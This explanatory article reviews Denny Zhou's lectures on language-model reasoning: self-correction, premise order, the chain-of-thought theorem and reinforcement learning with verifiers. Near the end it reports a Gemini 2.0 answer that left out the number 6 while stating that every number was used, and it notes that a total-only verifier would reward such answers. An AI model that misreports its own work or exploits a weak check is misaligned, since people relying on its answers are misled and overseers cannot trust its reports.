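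Even the old procedure of asking a model to review its answer now tends to help. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested it on five models without outside feedback, and on average it raised scores on every benchmark. The biggest gains came on satisfiability problems, which ask for true or false values that make a long logical formula true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, so the model can judge its own answer without an oracle. Review removed about two-thirds of the errors on these problems, and Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 97% to 100%.

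When answers are hard to check, models still change many correct ones to wrong ones when they review their work. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of all its answers on review but made 9.3% wrong. Only 34.2% had been right at first, so it lost more than a quarter of its correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames when it reviewed its clues, and it replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns.

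The weakness is therefore much reduced, especially for answers a model can check. It is less clear whether review is worth the extra computation, because Stav and colleagues did not compare it with self-consistency, which had outperformed debate in a 2023 comparison.

### Premise order

In Zhou's last example, the model gets a word problem wrong when one sentence is moved. Thomas withdraws $1000 in 20-dollar bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. His 50 bills become 40, then 20, then 60, worth $1200, which he changes into 240 five-dollar bills. The reordered version puts the sentence "He lost 10 bills while getting home" just before the question. The model then halves 50 bills to 25, triples them to get $1500, changes this into 300 five-dollar bills and subtracts the 10 lost bills at the end to get 290.

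Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, made 220 such pairs from GSM8K problems of at least five sentences, always leaving the question at the end. All four models did worse on the reordered problems, by about 10 points on average:

| Model | Original order (%) | Reordered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1 | 85.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4 | 79.5 |
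| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3 | 51.8 |

These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary reshuffle, because the researchers did the rewriting with help from a program that tried different orders until a model failed. They could use that order if it preserved the answer.

The new versions may also be unfair. People usually tell a story in the order it happened, and a hurried reader of the Thomas problem might well answer 290 too. The text does contain clues, because it says earlier that he pays "after getting home" and uses half of the "remaining" bills. Chen and colleagues dropped problems that could not be reordered without changing the answer, allowed small changes of wording, and checked every rewritten problem by hand. Still, 45% of GPT-4-turbo's errors came from overlooking the order of events, which is also the mistake a human reader is most likely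 to make.

GPT-4-turbo also got an arithmetic problem wrong when its facts were reordered. A rink has 12 red bumper cars, 2 fewer green ones, three times as many blue as green, and some yellow ones, making 75 in all. The task is to find the number of yellow cars, which is 23. Mentioning the yellow cars before the blue ones doesn't change the answer, but GPT-4-turbo then left out the blue cars and answered 53.

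The logic problems in the same study avoid the ambiguity because their rules hold in any order. Each problem gives facts about Alice and rules in invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and the model must prove a conclusion. Chen and colleagues accepted a proof only if every step was valid. With twelve rules, PaLM 2-L proved 88.0% of the conclusions when the rules were in the order of the proof, and 57.5% when they were reversed. GPT-4-turbo fell from 96.5% to between 76.0% and 84.5%, depending on the order. GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro lost more than 40 percentage points on some problems.

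The errors suggest that reordering hurt because models tended to use rules in the order they appeared. When the next rule did not yet apply, they often invented the missing fact. Irrelevant rules also lowered scores. Adding ten of them cut GPT-4-turbo's score on twelve-rule problems from 96.5% to 57.5% even in the best order, a larger drop than any reordering had caused for that model.

*Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) proposes, as one remedy, training models on the same problems with the premises shuffled into many orders. Premise order still affected results in tests from 2025 and 2026. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises significantly reduced human-like fallacies in most of the models, so a change of order can also help. In *Lost in Reordering* (2026), which used GSM8K questions in Hindi and Malayalam,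 models lost between about 3 and 33 points under one prompt, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B losing about 4.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) is the closest successor to the 2024 logic test. It tested reasoning models on problems with 50 to 100 clauses, and shuffling the clauses significantly lowered performance. Long reasoning before the answer therefore does not remove the effect of order, at least on problems of that length.

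In October 2026, Jiang and Zhai found that reshuffling the statements in their line-of-people task changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. This does not contradict the 2024 study, which compared shuffled rules with rules in an order that matched the proof. Jiang and Zhai's original prompts were already in random order, so they compared one shuffle with another.

In their tests, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort answered more than 99% of questions correctly about lines of up to 1,024 people, so the order of the statements could have made almost no difference. With 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% when the researchers reshuffled the statements and also reversed some of them ("Bob is behind Amy" for "Amy is in front of Bob"). However, the task has a shortcut, because the questions are always about the two ends of the line and a single statement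 about the person at one end is enough to answer them. Strong models can now largely handle disordered statements in this simple task, but it does not require the long chains of deduction where order hurt performance most in 2024. The effect of order on those longer problems remains untested in the strongest current models.

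## The theorem, the reception and Zhou's later revisions

Zhou's examples show that models are more accurate when they write out their steps. To explain why, he used a theorem he had proved with Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu and Tengyu Ma. The theorem compares what a transformer can compute before it produces a single token with what it can compute over many tokens.

### Why extra tokens add power

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text at once, using only the results of the layer below. A model with 32 layers can therefore chain roughly 32 dependent operations before producing a token, however long the question is. Each token it writes becomes input for another pass through the stack, so a model that writes more tokens can chain more operations.

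Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and someone calls out rearrangements. "Swap the first two" gives B A C D E, "move the last cup to the front" then gives E B A C D, and "swap the first two" again gives B E A C D. A model that writes out the row after every call only has to apply one rearrangement at a time, while a model that answers without writing out these steps has to work through the whole list within its fixed number of layers.

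Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, stated the general result in terms of Boolean circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn input bits into an output bit. For any polynomial T(n), they proved that

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve on inputs of length n. The right side is the set that transformers can solve by writing about T(n) intermediate tokens. These transformers have a fixed number of layers and store each number in a fixed number of bits. Their embedding size, the length of the vector that represents each token, grows with the logarithm of n.

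The proof builds a transformer that writes the value of one gate per token. Take a circuit for "x₂ and not x₁", with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1:

1. The vector that marks the current position also stores the type of the next gate and which earlier values it needs. The first gate is NOT, applied to x₁.
2. Attention, which lets a transformer look back over the text, fetches the 0.
3. A small network inside the layer computes the gate, and the model writes 1.
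4. The next gate is AND, applied to x₂ and the value just written. The model writes 1, which is the answer.

The other half of the result concerns models that answer directly. With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, they can compute no more than a shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can. Such a circuit cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an even number of ones. Adding a chain of thought doesn't help if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, because a shallow circuit can try every possible chain in parallel.

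Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks, including the rearrangement of five objects. Without intermediate steps, accuracy on that task mostly stayed near 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the model more to learn from, the researchers also trained models to predict the same intermediate results at the input positions, without writing extra tokens. On the three tasks they considered serial, writing the steps always worked better, especially in models with few layers.

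### How far the limit on direct answers reaches

Two other groups had reached similar conclusions in 2023. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using remainders after division by a prime instead of ordinary numbers. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer all such problems directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input. If the transformer writes out its steps in ordinary mathematical notation, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations. Their result covers fewer problems than the 2024 theorem, but its steps are much more like the ones people write.

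In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) asked what problems a transformer can solve with different numbers of steps. A logarithmic number of steps adds little. A number proportional to the input length is enough to simulate any finite-state machine, a device with a fixed set of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof assumes slightly non-standard versions of attention and of normalization, the rescaling of values inside the network.

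An older result sounds even stronger, but its proof relied on unrealistic assumptions, including numbers with infinite precision. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), Pablo Barceló and two other researchers proved in 2019 that an idealized transformer that takes its own output back as input is as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Li and colleagues instead assumed fixed precision, as in real hardware.

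"Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems" allows a different transformer for every input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use one for all lengths. Zhou's 2025 Stanford slides state the theorem for "constant-size transformers", which is slightly too strong because the embedding size grows with input length.

On the same slide, Zhou writes that a model answering directly "either requires a huge depth or cannot solve at all". For the cups, "huge" is an exaggeration. A network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs and keep pairing the results, so doubling the length of the list adds only one more round. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) calculates that a 32-layer transformer can handle any problem of this finite-state kind on inputs of up to 107 symbols. An 80-layer transformer, as deep as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, can handle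 inputs of up to about 440,000.

A better example for Zhou's claim is evaluating an arbitrary circuit, another task Li and colleagues tested. Each gate may depend on the one before, and most complexity theorists believe no general shortcut exists.

### "Can solve any problem"

The theorem also led to an argument on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, apparently in September 2024. The user candiddevmike quoted a line saying that transformers "can solve any problem" if they are allowed to generate as many reasoning tokens as they need, and objected that one could say the same of humans given enough generations to think. The line's author isn't named in the thread, but its opening, "We have mathematically proven", suggests one of the four people behind the theorem. Zhou is the most likely because the line closely matches his slides, but this is unconfirmed.

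The best objection came from the user wizzwizz4, who accepted that a large enough transformer can represent any algorithm but said that "finding the correct algorithms is the hard part". Defenders answered that critics had misread a result about what a type of machine can compute at all. One of them, krackers, pointed out that earlier work had ruled out whole classes of problems for models that answer directly, so being able to solve them with intermediate steps is a real gain.

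Both sides were right about different things, but the proof supports wizzwizz4. The researchers store the circuit in the vectors that mark positions, so the transformer has the algorithm from the start and only has to carry it out. For a fixed input length, every yes-or-no question has some circuit, even if it is just a huge table of answers. If such tables count, the claim about "any problem" is nearly empty, since nobody can write down the table without already knowing the answers. The theorem, however, covers only circuits of polynomial size.

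The theorem's negative half, the limit on direct answers, applies to every transformer that fits the assumptions, once inputs are long enough. If no choice of parameters lets a model answer a problem directly, no amount of training will. The positive half shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) examined that gap in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asking which problems a transformer can learn from short chains of thought and then reliably solve with longer ones. In their idealized model of learning, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking positions, all such problems lie in TC⁰, a class of shallow circuits that already bounds what transformers can do without any steps. Under this stricter test, chains of thought therefore no longer take transformers beyond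 that bound.

Long computations keep overwriting stored values, and a transformer has trouble finding the latest one in a long text. To get around the barrier, Kraus and colleagues gave each memory cell its own label, from a vocabulary that grows with the problem, and had the model record changes ("from 3 to 5") instead of bare values. The model can then work out the current value by counting changes. In their experiments, models trained from scratch with ordinary steps failed on longer problems, and those trained with labels and recorded changes did better. The same ideas improved prompts for existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

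Feng and colleagues had reported that their models generalized well to longer inputs, so models do not always fail on them. Success seems to depend largely on the form of the steps. The 2024 theorem gives little guidance on that form because Zhou and his coauthors chose the steps themselves.

Memory is another limit, because a model rereads everything it has written and so its context has to grow with the number of steps. *PENCIL* (2025) proposes deleting intermediate text that the model no longer needs.

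The theorem also cannot explain why models sometimes improve after training on wrong or swapped steps, a puzzle from earlier in the debate. In the proof, every intermediate token carries a correct value that later steps use. As Li and colleagues point out, this fits the failure of dots in the chain-of-thought experiments.

### What learners and teachers took from the lecture

The lecture itself seems to have drawn no press coverage or published critique. The evidence of its reception comes from learners' notes and other people's teaching, which show what people found memorable more than whether the lecture was correct.

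In *LLM Agents MOOC*, a participant named Zhou's session as one of the highlights of the course. Another learner covered only chain-of-thought decoding, Wang and Zhou's method, and introduced reasoning in language models as the basis of reasoning in agents. *Lecture 01*, a learner's notes, covers Song's overview but leaves the section for Zhou's part empty.

Notes dated 20 January 2025 on Zhou's lecture follow the slides closely but change the meaning of their central term, reasoning, to the ability to derive answers logically from minimal examples. Zhou's definition refers only to the text between question and answer and doesn't require logic. The way the lecture opens makes this mistake easy to make.

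Later writers have repeated the definition without the rest of the argument. Po (2026) quotes it in *Reasoning LLMs*, slides for a course at City University of Hong Kong, under the heading "The Hidden Computation", which is an odd label because the model writes the text out. *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an overview based mainly on the Stanford talk, praises the definition for avoiding the philosophical debate. The overview's main lesson is that pretrained models can already reason and that researchers have to bring the ability out.

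Zhou also reused the material, offering a talk with the same title at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. In the abstract, he promised to cover the key ideas and the limitations, and said that listeners needed no background.

### Three versions of the talk

Zhou gave an earlier version of the lecture in April 2024 and a very different one at Stanford on 29 April 2025.

| | April 2024 | Berkeley, September 2024 | Stanford, April 2025 |
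|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Learning from a few examples | Learning from a few examples | A definition of reasoning |
| Place of the theorem | Near the end, as theory | In the middle, to explain why steps help | At the start, and again to justify longer outputs |
| Main way to get steps | Prompting and decoding | Prompting and decoding | Reinforcement learning |
| Section on weaknesses | Yes | Yes | No |

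Zhou opens his April 2024 slides with a Mother's Day note from his young son: "My mom is as smart as AI". He also explains why chatbots can answer without examples in the prompt. Developers fine-tune a model on questions and answers from many tasks, and Zhou describes this as a "many-shot" prompt with so many examples that it is too big to load and is stored in the model's parameters instead.

On 12 September 2024, three days after the Berkeley lecture, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Lecture 01*, a learner's notes on the follow-up course that Xinyun Chen opened in January 2025, records rapid progress in reasoning models since that September. This progress supported Zhou's main claim, that steps before an answer matter, but made his prompting methods look dated.

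At Stanford, Zhou called prompting approaches "actually weird", because nobody who asks another person a question first shows them similar problems with solutions, or adds "let's think step by step" at the end. But in the same slides he still recommends asking a model to recall a related problem, and still favours self-consistency over a single answer. The slides link to OpenAI's announcement of o1 right after the GSM8K results for self-consistency.

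Zhou left the three weaknesses out of the Stanford slides without comment. In later tests the weaknesses were smaller but still present, so the omission is better read as a change of subject than as a claim that researchers had solved them. He did keep part of the lesson on self-correction, in a different form. He had argued in 2024 that a model needs reliable outside feedback to fix its answers, and in 2025 he argued that it needs the same kind of feedback to learn.

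### Reinforcement learning fine-tuning

Zhou built up the method at Stanford from the faults of a simpler one. Supervised fine-tuning uses step-by-step solutions that people have written. In Zhou's judgement, the result generalizes poorly and making the training bigger does not help much. The first repair was to replace the human solutions with correct ones that the model had written itself. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning turns this into a loop:

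1. The model writes several step-by-step solutions to each problem in a set.
2. A verifier, such as a program that compares the final answer with the known one, marks each solution right or wrong.
3. Training raises the probability of the right solutions and lowers that of the wrong ones.
4. The updated model writes new solutions, and the process repeats.

It may seem strange that a model's own solutions should teach it more than a person's. Zhou's answer is that training should directly optimize what developers want. In the notation used earlier for self-consistency, with R(a) as the verifier's score for answer a, that is the average score

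J = Σ P(r, a | q) × R(a), summed over all r and a

The probabilities here are the model's own. Developers can find out which parameter changes would raise J by sampling solutions from the model and making each one more or less likely according to its score. Human solutions come from a different distribution, and copying them well does not guarantee that the model will reach the right answer when it writes its own.

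The formula depends entirely on R, which is why Zhou called a reliable verifier "the most crucial" part, ahead of the choice of algorithm. One of his own slides shows how easily a check can fail. To illustrate the beauty of LLM reasoning, he gave a puzzle that Google's Gemini 2.0 had answered in its thinking mode in December 2024. The task was to make 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, using each once, with only addition and multiplication. The model noticed that 2025 is 45 × 45 and answered:

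(10 × 4 + 5) × (9 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1)

Both brackets equal 45, but the answer leaves out the 6, although the model's output included a statement that every number had been used exactly once. Training with a verifier that checked only the total would reward this solution and produce more like it. If the verifier also checked that each number appeared exactly once, it would reject this solution and accept, for example, (10 × 4 + 5) × (3 × 6 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1).

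The method predates 2025, and Zhou traced it to ReFT, a paper from January 2024, eight months before the Berkeley lecture. Zhou's April 2024 slides include reinforcement learning only in a list of machine learning approaches, under the question of whether the field had met his expectation of learning from a few examples.

In the Stanford talk, Zhou also used the theorem in a new way, arguing that developers should scale up the length of a model's output because more tokens allow more computation. The theorem does show that some problems need long outputs, but it gives no reason to expect a longer output to be better, since that depends on what training rewards.

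The main drawback Zhou named was that not every task has an answer a program can check. Proofs written for a proof checker and code with good tests can be checked this way, but essays and business plans cannot. For the next breakthroughs, he therefore wanted models to solve tasks "beyond unique verifiable answers" and researchers to build real applications instead of solving benchmarks.

He returned to Stanford on 10 November 2025 to give a guest lecture in a course on self-improving AI agents. The course schedule lists only the title, "LLM Reasoning" (Stanford, 2025), so it is unclear whether he revised the argument again. No slides from that lecture or from any talk in 2026 appear to be public.

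In April 2024, Zhou listed hopes for AI on a slide, including "Solve hardest math problems", and then set them aside for his "little expectation". OpenAI's mathematical result came only two years later, in May 2026.
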